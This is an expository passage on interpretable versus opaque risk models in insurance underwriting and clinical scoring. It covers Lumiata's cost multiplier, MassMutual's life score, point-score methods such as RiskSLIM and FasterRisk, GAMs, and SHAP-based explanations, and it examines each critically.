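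A precision of 65% is also less impressive if many groups were already suitable. Kshirsagar and colleagues estimate that the insurer could have lowered its quotes by at least 5% for about half of all groups and still made a profit. If exactly half were suitable, an underwriter who gave every group the discount would be right 50 times out of 100, and the traffic light would raise that to 65.

The researchers calculated that the rule would have 84% precision and 96% recall if it used perfect predictions of allowed costs. They call their model "near optimal", which is generous for precision, since 35 of every 100 green lights are mistakes, compared with 16 under perfect predictions. Even with perfect predictions, some green lights would still be mistakes, partly because allowed costs differ from paid costs. In the example of the $1,000 deductible, the correct trends are 1.10 for allowed costs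 and 1.20 for paid costs, so the light would be green and the underwriter would cut a price that was already right. Across a whole group, the gap between the two trends is usually much smaller, because most of the spending is far above the deductible.

### Reading the lift plot

The estimate that half the groups could have had a discount comes from a chart called a lift plot. To make it, the researchers divided Lumiata's predicted trend by the insurer's for each group, sorted the groups by this ratio and split them into ten bands of about 65. For each band, they then divided actual costs by the costs the insurer had predicted. This actual-to-expected ratio was below 0.95 in all five bands where Lumiata's predictions were lowest relative to the insurer's. It would have been about 1 in all ten bands if Lumiata's model had added nothing.

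This is good evidence that the model found information the insurer's formula had missed, but weaker evidence about profit. Each point is an average, so a band at 0.93 can include many groups that cost more than expected. The researchers also divided every band's ratio by the overall ratio for all 648 groups, which the paper does not report. If the insurer had underestimated total costs and the overall ratio was 1.05, a band plotted at 0.95 would have had an actual ratio of 0.95 × 1.05, or almost exactly 1, leaving no room for a discount. If the insurer had overestimated them, there would have been more room than the plot shows.

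### Does a multiplier make the model usable?

Kshirsagar and colleagues argue that underwriters need a signal they can read quickly, because they handle too many quotes to study each one at length. Underwriters already work with rates made by multiplying factors together, and Lumiata's prediction can be expressed as one more factor. Staff with no technical training can therefore use the model without knowing where the factor came from, which, they argue, makes it simpler to deploy. The paper also concludes that machine-learning models can be about as interpretable as traditional actuarial methods.

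The paper's description of the job is believable because the paper documents the workload and prints the insurer's formulas, which multiply many factors for age and sex, area, industry and plan benefits. The model's prediction can become another factor in these formulas, but so can any other model's. An underwriter can also apply a factor of 0.95 without understanding it.

But the paper says that underwriters also need to be able to explain to a customer how they arrived at a rate, and that the insurer could not have granted all of Lumiata's recommendations, because other calculations and the underwriters' judgment also count. Someone therefore has to decide which green lights to ignore. Suppose an underwriter knows that an employer has just hired 40 older workers. An age factor would let them see whether the rate already allows for this, but a green light would not.

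An actuary can check each factor in the insurer's formula, such as the one for area, against claims. The machine-learning model is harder to check, even though the multiplier it produces is readable. The average group in the test had 540 members with 4,000 inputs each, so its prediction depended on about two million values. The software passed these values through one set of trees, averaged the results and passed them through another set. The researchers also used SHAP to list the main drivers of each group's cost, so the multiplier is not their only argument for interpretability.

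The claim about non-technical users is untested. The study compared predictions with insurance claims, but it did not test whether underwriters understood the traffic light, followed it when it was right or overruled it when it was wrong. It supports the narrower conclusion that an insurer could add such a score to its process without changing its formulas or retraining its staff in statistics. That could still help an insurer with tens of thousands of quotes to process.

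### From a pilot to a kidney-care company

Most of the paper's "Deployment" section describes a plan. The companies had run only a pilot, in which Lumiata predicted costs for groups whose results the insurer already had. The savings are what the insurer could have offered if it had used the model at the time. The researchers then proposed a monthly routine. The insurer would send three years of claims along with its own predictions for groups due to renew, and Lumiata would retrain its models and return one recommendation per group. The two companies would also check that basic figures, such as membership and past costs, agreed within 5%, because in the pilot their records had differed on when a claim occurred and who belonged to a group.

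Lumiata announced in a press release that its underwriting models had won a "Deployed Application" award from the conference on Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence. The paper gives no results from live quotes. Such results would have been slow to arrive, since the researchers put the delay between a prediction and its verification at 20 months.

In April 2022, Somatus, an American company that manages care for people with kidney disease, announced that it had bought "strategic assets" from Lumiata. Healthcare Innovation's *Kidney Care Provider Somatus Acquires Lumiata* (2022) reports that Somatus wanted to predict which patients would become expensive and whose disease would get worse. Those predictions help to choose patients for extra care, which is a different task from pricing an employer's health plan. The sale leaves the claim about easy operation without a known case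 of sustained use by underwriters, though it doesn't prove that the pricing model failed.

### MassMutual's life score

*Transforming Underwriting in the Life Insurance Industry* (Maier, Carlotto and colleagues, 2019) describes how MassMutual's data scientists built a mortality model from 908,000 life insurance applications, with 15,700 deaths among the applicants. They drew on the company's record of nearly a million applications made between 1999 and 2014, which included laboratory results and health questionnaires. The model has nearly 60 inputs, far fewer than Lumiata's, and the company's doctors helped choose them.

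The model is a random survival forest, a large collection of decision trees. At each branch, the computer looks for the question that best separates applicants who lived longer from those who died sooner. It might split them by blood pressure, then split each group by a different measurement. Each tree ends in small groups of similar applicants, and the computer adds up each group's death rates year by year. If 2 of 1,000 die in the first year and 3 of the remaining 998 in the second, the total after two years is about 0.005, which statisticians call the cumulative hazard. Unlike in gradient boosting, the computer grows the trees separately and averages their results.

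The company ranks each applicant's cumulative hazard after ten years against those of people of the same sex and smoking status in the same five-year age band. The life score is the applicant's position in that ranking, from 0 for the highest risk to 100 for the lowest. A 55-year-old non-smoking man with a score of 87 has a lower predicted risk than another with a score of 53, but the scores do not show how much lower. A 35-year-old woman with a score of 87 may have a very different chance of dying than the man with the same score, because each score is relative to its own group.

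The life score is easy to read as a ranking, but it can't be used as a multiplier on a mortality table. It affects the price through MassMutual's existing risk classes: ultra-preferred, select-preferred and standard for non-smokers, and two more for tobacco users. Each class already has its own premiums. MassMutual sets the score limits so that each class receives about the same share of applicants as in the past, which lets actuaries keep their pricing assumptions.

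### Testing the score against underwriters

MassMutual compared the model with its underwriters by rerunning about 650,000 past applications. Suppose that in one year, underwriters considered 100 non-smoking women aged 35, put 50 in the best class, 15 in the second and 30 in the third, and declined 5. The researchers would sort the same 100 women by life score and put the top 50 in the best class, the next 15 in the second, and so on. Both methods put the same number of people in each class, so any difference in deaths came from which people they chose.

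Over 15 years, the forest's best class for non-smokers had 6% fewer deaths than the underwriters' best class. The best class chosen by a Cox model, which people could have interpreted by reading its hazard ratios, had 8% more deaths than the underwriters' class, and a randomly selected class had 57% more. A follow-up paper in *AI Magazine*, *Improving the Accuracy and Transparency of Underwriting with AI* (2020), reports a 9% reduction in claims in the healthiest pool. Policies issued with the score were only a few years old by then, so this figure too is probably based more on past applications than on new claims.

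The simulation assumes that everyone kept their policy until death, and it leaves out information that underwriters had but the model did not, such as prescriptions and driving records. Maier and colleagues regard the result as conservative for this reason. The cases where the two methods disagreed suggest that each detected risks the other missed. On a scale where 100 is the average death rate in the underwriters' best class, adjusted for age and sex, people whom both methods put in the best class had a rate of 84. The rate was 226 for people whom the underwriters put there but the model rated worse than standard, and 177 for people whom the model put there but the underwriters rated worse than standard. An insurer that relied on either method alone would have undercharged some high-risk people.

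### How the score entered underwriting

MassMutual introduced the score in stages. It first ran the system alongside ordinary underwriting on 1,000 cases. It then used the score to make offers only in the best class, to applicants aged 17 to 40 seeking up to $1 million of cover. Later it raised the limits to age 59 and $3 million, and finally it added all classes rated standard or better. By 2019, 90% of applications within these limits went through the system.

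Thousands of automated rules, written by underwriters and doctors, cap the class that an applicant can receive, whatever the score. For example, a high body mass index rules out a preferred class. When a rule applies, an underwriter can override it, ask for more information or accept the worse class. Underwriters also see a list, produced by a method similar to SHAP, of the factors that contributed most to the score. Doctors review individual cases and approve each new version of the model, about twice a year.

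Maier and colleagues report that the system cut the time to issue a policy by more than 25% for some applicants and saved millions of dollars in two years. Over 30% more applicants accepted offers in the best class when the model made the decision. These figures come from the company, and some of the gains may be due to the digital application and the automated rules, which would also have saved time with a simpler score.

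Kell (2025), in *MassMutual's CIO says a years-long data overhaul helped...*, reports that the company's groundwork also included 36 months spent building a new data platform. According to the article, the mortality model still helps manage risk and price policies.

The system remains in use and has grown. MassMutual's *Information about our life insurance and disability income insurance underwriting practices* describes algorithmic underwriting for people aged 17 to 59 who want up to $3 million of cover, the same limits as in 2019. The document doesn't name the life score. A second programme, MassExpress, can approve people up to age 50 without blood or urine tests, using medical records and credit data. In MassMutual's *Coverpath Underwriting Outcomes Reference Sheet* (2022), about 25% of qualifying applicants were offered cover without these tests, and the limit was $1 million, which has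 since risen to $3 million. The company sends some eligible applicants for tests at random to check what it would have missed. It also warns applicants that an algorithm may put them in a different class than an underwriter would.

The company still had about 230 underwriters for life insurance and related long-term care products when the Massachusetts Division of Insurance examined its practices in 2022. Applicants who are declined or charged more than standard rates receive a notice with the reason, and can ask an underwriter and a senior colleague to look at the case again.

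MassMutual's experience is strong evidence that insurers will sometimes use a model they cannot follow. The company had tried an interpretable model and chose the forest because it was more accurate. A GAM, which is also interpretable, might have come closer to the forest's accuracy, but the company did not try one because software for large survival datasets was limited. MassMutual also owned the model and the data, employed the doctors who questioned the model, and could limit its mistakes with rules that anyone could read. We can't tell from this case which of these safeguards were necessary. Lumiata's traffic light was at least as easy to read as a life score, so readability alone is unlikely to explain why only MassMutual's model has a documented record of routine use.

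### Explaining the score to customers and selling it to other insurers

The follow-up paper argues that insurers can win customers' trust by being open about how they score people. In February 2019, MassMutual launched a free website, MyLifeScore360, for people who wanted to understand their risk before applying. Visitors answer as few as ten questions on topics such as age, height, weight and smoking, then receive a score between 1 and 100 and a report on the factors behind it (MassMutual, *Data Science & Transparency*, 2019 annual report).

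The tool explains a different calculation from the one that sets the price. Sears Merritt, who led data science at MassMutual, told Digital Insurance that it was a simplified version of LifeScore360, the company's professional product. Its ten questions don't cover blood test results, so a person might score 90 on the website and then get a worse class because of a liver result. If one of the automated rules determined their class, even a perfect explanation of the score would not explain the class.

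MassMutual has also worked on explaining actual decisions. *Systems and methods for risk factor predictive modeling with model explanations*, its patent on underwriting without laboratory tests, states that such systems can be a black box to users. It describes software that uses SHAP to produce an explanation when a model classifies an applicant as high risk. The patent shows what MassMutual designed, which may differ from what its customers receive.

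MassMutual also tried to sell the score to competitors through a subsidiary, LifeScore Labs. According to MassMutual, LifeScore360 showed underwriters a score, the factors behind it and a suggested range of scores for each risk class. In 2018 the reinsurer Swiss Re agreed to offer it in its underwriting software and to support its use in reinsurance. Even so, Coverager's *LifeScore Labs* reports that the business struggled to find a sustainable market and that MassMutual closed the service, although it said it would keep using what it had learned in its own underwriting.

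Coverager does not explain why insurers weren't more interested. They may have had good reason to hesitate, because the model was trained on data from MassMutual's applicants. A score of 87 might not have meant the same thing at an insurer with older customers, different sales channels or stricter medical checks. To find out, that insurer would have needed years of its own applications matched to deaths, and with those records it could consider building its own score.

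## Scores and models whose workings can be read

An underwriter could read Lumiata's traffic light and MassMutual's life score but could not recalculate either. Hospital staff have long used scores that they can calculate by hand. CHADS₂, for example, estimates the risk of stroke for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke. A total of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 means a risk of 18.2%. According to *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016), a panel of experts chose these inputs and points. Many other scores are simplified regressions.

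### Turning a regression into points

A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs to get the log-odds of an event. The odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose a hospital fits this model to predict deaths among patients with pneumonia (the weights are invented):

log-odds of death = −3.5 + 0.6 × (aged 65 or over) + 1.0 × (confused) + 0.8 × (low blood pressure) + 0.5 × (fast breathing)

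Each input is again 1 or 0. To turn the weights into points, the hospital chooses the amount of log-odds that one point will represent. If it chooses the smallest weight, 0.5, it divides every weight by 0.5 and rounds the result.

| Input | Weight | Weight ÷ 0.5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Confused | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Low blood pressure | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Fast breathing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |

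A nurse adds up the points. To convert the total to a risk, the hospital multiplies it by the unit, adds the constant of −3.5 and changes the log-odds back into a probability:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(3.5 − 0.5 × points))

The hospital does this once for every possible total and prints the answers on a card.

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 2.9% | 4.7% | 7.6% | 11.9% | 18.2% | 26.9% | 37.8% |

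Each point multiplies the odds by exp(0.5) = 1.65, so a points score works much like an actuary's relative factors, except that the factors apply to the odds instead of the risk. This hardly matters when the risk is low, so the first point multiplies the risk by 1.62. It matters more as the risk rises, and the sixth point multiplies the risk by only 1.40.

### What rounding and cut-offs lose

Three kinds of patient score 2 points in this example: one who is confused, one with low blood pressure, and one over 65 who is breathing fast. The card gives them all a risk of 7.6%, but the regression gives 7.6%, 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively. A smaller unit would reduce these differences. A unit of 0.1 would make the points 6, 10, 8 and 5, which match the regression exactly but are harder to remember and add up.

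Cut-offs can lose more. The score treats a patient of 64 like one of 20, and a patient of 65 like one of 95. *Prognostic value of early point-of-care blood gas analysis* gives an example from critically ill patients. Each extra mmol/L of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, went with 33% higher odds of death. At that rate, a patient with a level of 10 has about seven times the odds of a patient with a level of 3. When the researchers split patients at 2.2, these two fell into the same group, and the association between lactate and death was only borderline significant. (The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the second analysis adjusted for other measurements.)

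Ustun and Rudin tested common shortcuts for building risk scores on six public datasets, with at most five inputs per score. They measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk. One task was to predict which of 32,561 people in American census data earned more than $50,000.

| Method | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Round each weight to a whole number | 0.787 | 10.5% |
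| Scale the largest weight to 5, then round | 0.813 | 19.5% |
| Give every input one point, plus or minus | 0.814 | 25.4% |
| Choose whole-number points directly | 0.854 | 2.6% |

On another dataset of marketing calls, simple rounding turned every weight into zero. The score then gave every customer the same 11.9% chance of opening a bank account. Since 11.3% of them did, the score was well calibrated but useless for predicting which customers would.

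The shortcuts' calibration errors in the table are larger than they need to be, because Ustun and Rudin treated each point as a full unit of log-odds even after scaling the weights. This makes predictions too extreme, as leaving out the 0.5 would when making the hospital's card. They found that recalibrating the scores helped but could not restore the lost ranking, and in some scores people with higher totals still had lower observed risks.

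### Letting a computer choose the points

The last row of the table is Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM. It searches whole-number points between −5 and 5 from the start. The census data has 36 possible inputs, so there are about 38 billion possible scores that use exactly five of them. Integer optimisation avoids trying them all. The computer takes a large group of scores, such as all those that give marriage at least 3 points, and calculates the best fit that any of them could achieve. If that is worse than the fit of a score it has already found, it discards the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group and repeats the calculation.

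When the search finishes, the computer has proved that no other score within the limits fits the data better. If the search runs out of time, the computer can still calculate how far its best score might be from the optimum. After 20 minutes, RiskSLIM had proved its score optimal for two of the six datasets.

Proving that a score is the best fit is useful when doctors set limits on it. Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital to build a score for seizures in intensive care from 5,427 recordings of brain activity. With six inputs, the score had an AUC of 0.819. The doctors then asked for at most four inputs, along with other restrictions, and the AUC fell to 0.801. A regression with 29 inputs reached 0.844. Because the four-input score was provably the best fit within those limits, the doctors could attribute the loss to their own requirements and decide whether the convenience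 was worth it.

RiskSLIM's risks are coarse, however. For totals of 1 to 5, the seizure score gives risks of 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. The same percentages appear in RiskSLIM's scores for income and breast cancer, because each point always adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.72. The scale has no values between 27% and 50%, so it is little help to a doctor who would treat a patient at 40% but not at 30%.

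*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) brings back the adjustable unit. The method first finds a few inputs and decimal weights that fit well. It then tries about 20 units, and for each one it rounds the weights one at a time, choosing whichever rounding harms the fit least. It no longer proves that no better score exists, but in the paper's tests it ranked cases better than RiskSLIM and took minutes on a laptop. On credit data, RiskSLIM hit a 15-minute limit as soon as a score had more than one input.

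### Points from boosted trees and checklists from language models

A point score can also be built from a black-box model. *SHAPoint* (Meirman, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) trains a boosted model and uses SHAP to measure how much each input moved each patient's prediction. For each of the most important inputs, a small decision tree then groups values that had similar effects. The group with the lowest risk gets 0 points, and the others get points in proportion to their average effect.

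On 70,000 records of people with and without cardiovascular disease, this produced a sheet with three inputs. Systolic blood pressure adds up to 10 points, age up to 6 and cholesterol up to 4. The AUC was 0.784, compared with 0.799 for the boosted model. A nurse can follow every step from the sheet to the total, although the cut-offs came from a model that nobody could follow. Some cut-offs are awkward. A blood pressure of 134 adds 5 points and one of 135 adds 10, a bigger difference than the 4 points between ages 40 and 60.

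SHAPoint's results against FasterRisk are mixed, although Meirman and colleagues claim that it performs as well or better. With scores of similar length, SHAPoint had the higher AUC on the cardiovascular data (0.789 versus 0.745) but the lower one on breast tumours (0.978 versus 0.989) and intensive care (0.780 versus 0.798). With longer scores, it had the higher AUC in intensive care too. SHAPoint was also much faster, but a wait of a few minutes matters little to a hospital that builds a score only once.

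Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, argue that scores with even small whole-number weights, such as 5 and −3, require too much arithmetic for a busy ward. Their system, AgentScore, makes checklists in which every item is worth one point. A language-model agent, given summary statistics but no patient records, proposes items such as a fall in lung function of at least 15% from the patient's best result in five years. Ordinary software tests each item on the data and rejects those that predict poorly or overlap too much with others. A second agent removes items that make no medical sense, and a third assembles the checklist, which the software tests again.

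Across eight tasks from American hospital records, AgentScore's average AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk and 0.66 for RiskSLIM. Logistic regression reached 0.72 and a decision tree 0.73. AgentScore may have beaten the other scores partly because of its items, since RiskSLIM and FasterRisk could only choose among predefined inputs. The checks on the data mattered most, as the average AUC was 0.59 when a language model wrote checklists without them.

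Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also showed 18 clinicians checklists from AgentScore and scores from FasterRisk, and told them to assume both were equally accurate. The clinicians preferred to deploy the checklist in 81% of comparisons. They judged the checklists on paper, without using them on patients.

A checklist that gives one point per item can still give some measurements more weight than others. AgentScore's checklist for cystic fibrosis has one item for lung function of 50% or less of the expected value and another for 30% or less. Anyone at 30% or less meets both and gets 2 points, which is enough for a high-risk rating.

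### Clinicians and agents designing a score together

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a method that gives clinicians a larger part in building the model. An AI agent reads clinical notes, proposes yes-or-no questions, answers them for each patient and fits a logistic regression to the answers. A team of clinicians and data scientists then reviews the questions, weights and wrong predictions, and changes the agent's instructions for another round.

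The team first tried to predict brain injury in children who had hurt their heads. Doctors have to decide which of these children need a CT scan, which exposes them to radiation. The data came from 800 emergency visits at two hospital sites, and half of the visits were by children with a brain injury. The first five-question model had an AUC of 0.92, but one of its questions was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually know only after a scan. Many of the children had already been diagnosed when they arrived from other hospitals. Another question was whether the notes mentioned a standard coma scale, and the answer depended on how staff wrote notes as well as how ill the child was.

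The team removed the children who already had scan results. In the second model, a normal result on the coma scale raised the predicted risk for children aged two or over, so the team told the agent to reject weights whose direction contradicted medical expectations. The third model looked sensible and had an overall AUC of 0.90, but its AUC was 0.93 at one site and only 0.71 at the other, which supplied a quarter of the patients. After the team gave the sites equal weight, the AUC at the second site rose to 0.80.

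The final model had an overall AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.75 on the same notes for PECARN, the most widely used rule for these children. PECARN's designers wanted to miss as few injuries as possible, which AUC doesn't measure directly. But HACHI also produced fewer false alarms when the researchers set both to catch the same share of injuries. Half the sample had an injury, so a hospital would have to recalibrate the risks before showing them to anyone.

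In a second project, on kidney injury after surgery, the agent at first considered only patient characteristics. A clinician pointed out that the type of operation often matters more. Over three rounds, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.73, and the final model reached 0.76 on later patients, compared with 0.67 for an existing score. The result on later patients is more convincing because the team could see results on its main test data after every round and might have tuned the model to them.

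Each round took the team one or two hours. The developers write in *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026) that the clinicians' feedback went well beyond what they expected. A team that saw only the first AUC of 0.92 might have kept the model that relied on brain bleeds. Feng and colleagues have not yet tested either model in live use.

### Re-weighting a form that nurses already use

A hospital can also keep its existing score and change only the weights. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) reweights a form that nurses at three Johns Hopkins hospitals complete every shift. The form has 18 yes-or-no items, and totals of 6 and 13 separate low, moderate and high risk. The items and cut-offs stayed the same. The new weights could not be negative, and within the categories for age, medication and equipment,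 a more serious item could not score less than a milder one.

Re-weighting the form raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.90. XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, reached 0.93 with the same items, so the new weights closed more than half of the gap, and nurses could carry on filling in the form as before. With extra data from patients' records, the re-weighted score and XGBoost reached 0.91 and 0.94, respectively. The new weights include decimals such as 0.6 and 6.5, so the hospital would have to round them or use software to add up the score.

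It is less clear what the new weights predict. Only 498 of about 54,000 hospital stays included a fall, and nurses had tried to prevent falls among the patients who seemed most at risk. The researchers therefore labelled patients by the care they received. Patients who consistently got many intensive precautions, such as bed alarms or constant observation, counted as high-risk, and those who got almost none counted as low-risk. But nurses choose precautions partly by using the form, so weights that reproduce nurses' decisions score well in the study. The points for a fall in the six months before admission dropped from 5 to 0, which may only mean that a previous fall did not lead to more precautions once the other items were known.

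Of the study's 498 stays in which a patient fell, the original weights put 183 in the high-risk category and the new weights put 244 there. Among stays without a fall, high-risk ratings rose from 7,115 to 12,429, so the share of high-risk stays with a fall dropped from 2.5% to 1.9%. Precautions may have prevented some falls, so these figures can't settle which weights are better. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues claim that the new weights could protect another 35 high-risk patients a week, but this claim depends on labels that measure care.

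### Curves instead of points

A points score needs cut-offs because people can do only simple arithmetic at the bedside. If software does the calculation, a generalized additive model (GAM) can use a whole curve for each input. An explainable boosting machine is a GAM built by gradient boosting, in which each tree uses one input. The algorithm cycles through the inputs many times, producing curves that can follow gradual or sudden changes in the data. It then repeats the process on resampled data to give each curve a margin of error.

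These curves can reveal problems in the data. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Hospitals had treated these patients more intensively, and the treatment had more than offset the added danger from asthma. If a hospital used this model to decide whom to send home, it would withhold the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

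Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) returned to pneumonia in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, using records from 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. After adjustment for the other inputs, asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. The researchers found similar effects with every kind of model they used. A black box trained on these records would therefore probably contain the same error, but it would have no curve on which a doctor could notice it.

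They found a related pattern where doctors start treatment at a round number. If untreated risk rises steadily but treatment begins at a threshold, the observed risk can drop there. One example involves creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In the most recent of three sets of intensive care records, with 76,540 hospital stays, the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and lower above that. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. In all three sets, the risk linked to high blood sodium also fell at 150 mEq/L, where doctors gave more fluids.

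Lengerich and colleagues suggest that patients just below such thresholds might benefit from the same treatment. This is worth testing in a trial, but the curves can't show whether it is true. People on long-term dialysis, for example, often have very high creatinine even when they are stable, which could also lower the risk at the top of the range.

### When weights look like causes

The asthma weight may be accurate for some purposes. An insurer forecasting deaths among pneumonia patients should use it, provided that hospitals keep treating people with asthma the same way. A doctor deciding whether to provide that treatment needs to know what would happen without it, which the weight doesn't measure. The model is equally easy to inspect in both cases. The race factor in older kidney-function formulas was also easy to see, but that didn't settle what it meant or whether doctors should use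 it.

A modeller can delete the asthma curve, but that may not remove the problem. A model refitted without asthma may recover some of the effect from chronic lung disease, which was associated with 18% lower odds of death. The HACHI team forced weights to match medical expectations. Doing the same here would have rejected the asthma finding and made the model look sensible, but the doctors would have lost the clue that treatment was distorting their data.

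Correlated inputs make individual weights even less reliable. Liu and colleagues present two scores for breast lesions that FasterRisk built from the same data, with AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on new patients. One subtracts 2 points for an oval shape, while the other does not count oval shapes but adds a point for being 45 or older. For a 50-year-old with an oval lesion that has a clear edge, the first score gives a cancer risk of 6.0% and the second gives 9.7%. Both scores are easy to follow, but doctors can't tell from either one whether an oval shape matters in itself. Liu and colleagues see the choice as an advantage because doctors can pick the score that best fits their knowledge, but doctors could also pick the one that confirms a mistaken belief.

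A GAM also takes longer to read the more inputs it has. The pneumonia data has 46 inputs, so a GAM has 46 curves. If the modeller also allows pairs of inputs to interact, there are 1,035 possible pairs, each with its own surface. A GAM with the 4,000 inputs of Lumiata's cost model would have 4,000 curves, and an actuary who spent two minutes on each would need more than 130 hours to look at them all. Lengerich and colleagues wrote statistical tests that search the curves for jumps and reversals automatically.

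## What feature attribution adds to an opaque model

When a model has too many inputs for people to check the curve for each one, developers can leave it unchanged and explain its predictions one at a time. Feature attribution does this by giving each input a share of a prediction. SHAP, the method Lumiata used, calculates these shares using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

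### Sharing out a predicted cost

Suppose a model predicts these monthly costs for members of a health plan:

| Conditions | Predicted monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Neither | $400 |
| Diabetes only | $600 |
| Heart failure only | $800 |
| Both | $1,500 |

A member with both diabetes and heart failure costs $1,100 more than a member with neither. Diabetes alone adds $200 and heart failure alone adds $400. The remaining $500 arises only when someone has both, so it isn't obvious which condition it should be attributed to.

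The Shapley value settles this by adding the conditions in every possible order and averaging what each one adds. Diabetes raises the prediction by $200 if it comes first (from $400 to $600) and by $700 if it comes second (from $800 to $1,500), so its average is $450. Heart failure adds $400 if it comes first and $900 if it comes second, so its average is $650. The two shares add up to $1,100, and each includes half of the $500 that appears only when both conditions are present.

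The same rule works for any number of inputs:

share of an input = average, over all orders, of (prediction once the input is added − prediction just before)

The Shapley value is the only rule that divides the whole total among the inputs and also meets three conditions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists them. First, inputs that always make the same difference get equal shares. Second, an input that never makes a difference gets nothing. Third, if one model's predictions are the sum of two others', its shares are the sums of theirs. Game theorists have described the third condition as mathematically convenient but harder to justify than the others.

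Ten inputs can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so software takes shortcuts. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to speed up the calculation. KernelSHAP works with any model but tries only a sample of the possible combinations. Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a reference group and averages the predictions. The shares therefore account for the difference between a person's prediction and the reference group's average. In the example, the reference is a member with neither condition.

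### Dollar shares and actuarial factors

Kshirsagar and colleagues describe SHAP as similar to an actuarial formula, except that SHAP adds dollar shares to an average cost, while actuarial factors multiply it. An actuary's factor of 1.5 for diabetes applies to everyone with diabetes, but the SHAP share for diabetes is $450 for members who also have heart failure and $200 for a member with diabetes alone.

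Dollar shares would vary like this even if the model were a simple table of factors. If diabetes always multiplied a base cost of $400 by 1.5 and heart failure doubled it, a member with both would cost $1,200. Diabetes's share would be $300 for that member and $200 for a member with diabetes alone, although the factor is 1.5 for both.

*X-SHAP* (Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle, 2020) calculates the shares on the logarithmic scale instead, which turns them into factors. Diabetes multiplies the prediction by 1.5 if it is added first and by 1.875 if it is added second. Averaging the logarithms of these factors and converting back gives √(1.5 × 1.875) ≈ 1.68. For heart failure, the result is √(2 × 2.5) ≈ 2.24. The two factors multiply to 3.75, and $400 × 3.75 = $1,500.

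If the model is a log-link GLM with independent inputs, X-SHAP recovers the GLM's own factors, measured from each input's average. For other models, each factor applies only to the person whose prediction it explains. Dividing $1,500 by 1.68 gives about $890, but the model predicts $800 for a member with heart failure alone, so an underwriter shouldn't copy the 1.68 into a rating table.

X-SHAP also starts from the geometric mean of the reference group's predictions, whereas an actuary starts from the ordinary mean. If two reference members have predicted costs of $100 and $900, the geometric mean is $300 and the ordinary mean is $500. An insurer that multiplied its usual average cost by X-SHAP's factors would therefore charge too much.

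Insurers often use one model to predict the number of claims and another to predict the cost of each claim, then multiply the two predictions. *mSHAP* (Matthews and Hartman, 2021) combines the two models' SHAP values to explain the product, and is much faster than KernelSHAP. The method, which the paper applies to car insurance, solves a practical problem for actuaries, but it explains individual predictions and doesn't produce a table of factors.

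### What analysts can do with the shares

SHAP's shares add up to the full difference between a prediction and the average, so an analyst can list the largest shares and see how much of the difference the list leaves out. Kshirsagar and colleagues often found that 500 or fewer inputs accounted for 95% of a group's predicted cost. That is far fewer than 4,000 but still too many to read for each quote, and the inputs varied between groups.

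A breakdown can also show that strong signals have cancelled each other out. Padmanabhan and colleagues explain a prediction that one patient had about a 34% risk of heart disease, 19 percentage points below average. The type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk by 15 points, while a pattern on the patient's heart tracing raised it by 14. A doctor who saw only the total wouldn't know that the model had detected a serious warning sign.

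Attribution can also help find errors in the data. Padmanabhan and colleagues mention a pneumonia-detection model that relied on marks specific to each hospital's X-rays. If such a mark receives a large share of the attribution, an analyst has a reason to investigate. The clinicians who found a brain bleed among the inputs of a model for predicting brain injury could also have found it in a black box, from a list of the inputs with the largest shares. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values can prompt such investigations but doubt that the values can directly show whether a model contains an error.

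Analysts also average the size of the shares over many patients to see which inputs matter most overall. In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate were among the main contributors to predictions of sepsis. Doctors watch the same measurements, which is reassuring, although a model can use a sensible input in the wrong way. For a single case, the largest shares are possible reasons for an underwriter to give a customer or a lender to give a rejected applicant.

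LIME, another common method, estimates how the prediction would change if a person's record were slightly different. It makes many slightly altered copies of the record, runs the model on each copy and fits a linear regression to the results. The regression weights are the estimates. Suppose predicted cost rises with body mass index (BMI) up to 35 and then levels off. For someone with a BMI of 40, LIME gives BMI a weight near zero because a small change in BMI wouldn't affect the prediction. SHAP gives BMI a large positive share because it helps explain why the person's predicted cost is above average. LIME's weights don't have to add up to the prediction.

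### When a drug gets cheaper

Kshirsagar and colleagues propose a more ambitious use of SHAP, which they did not test. If the price of glipizide, a drug for type 2 diabetes, will fall by 20% next year, they suggest that the insurer could multiply the SHAP values for glipizide-related costs by 0.8 for every member who takes the drug, and so lower the group's rate.

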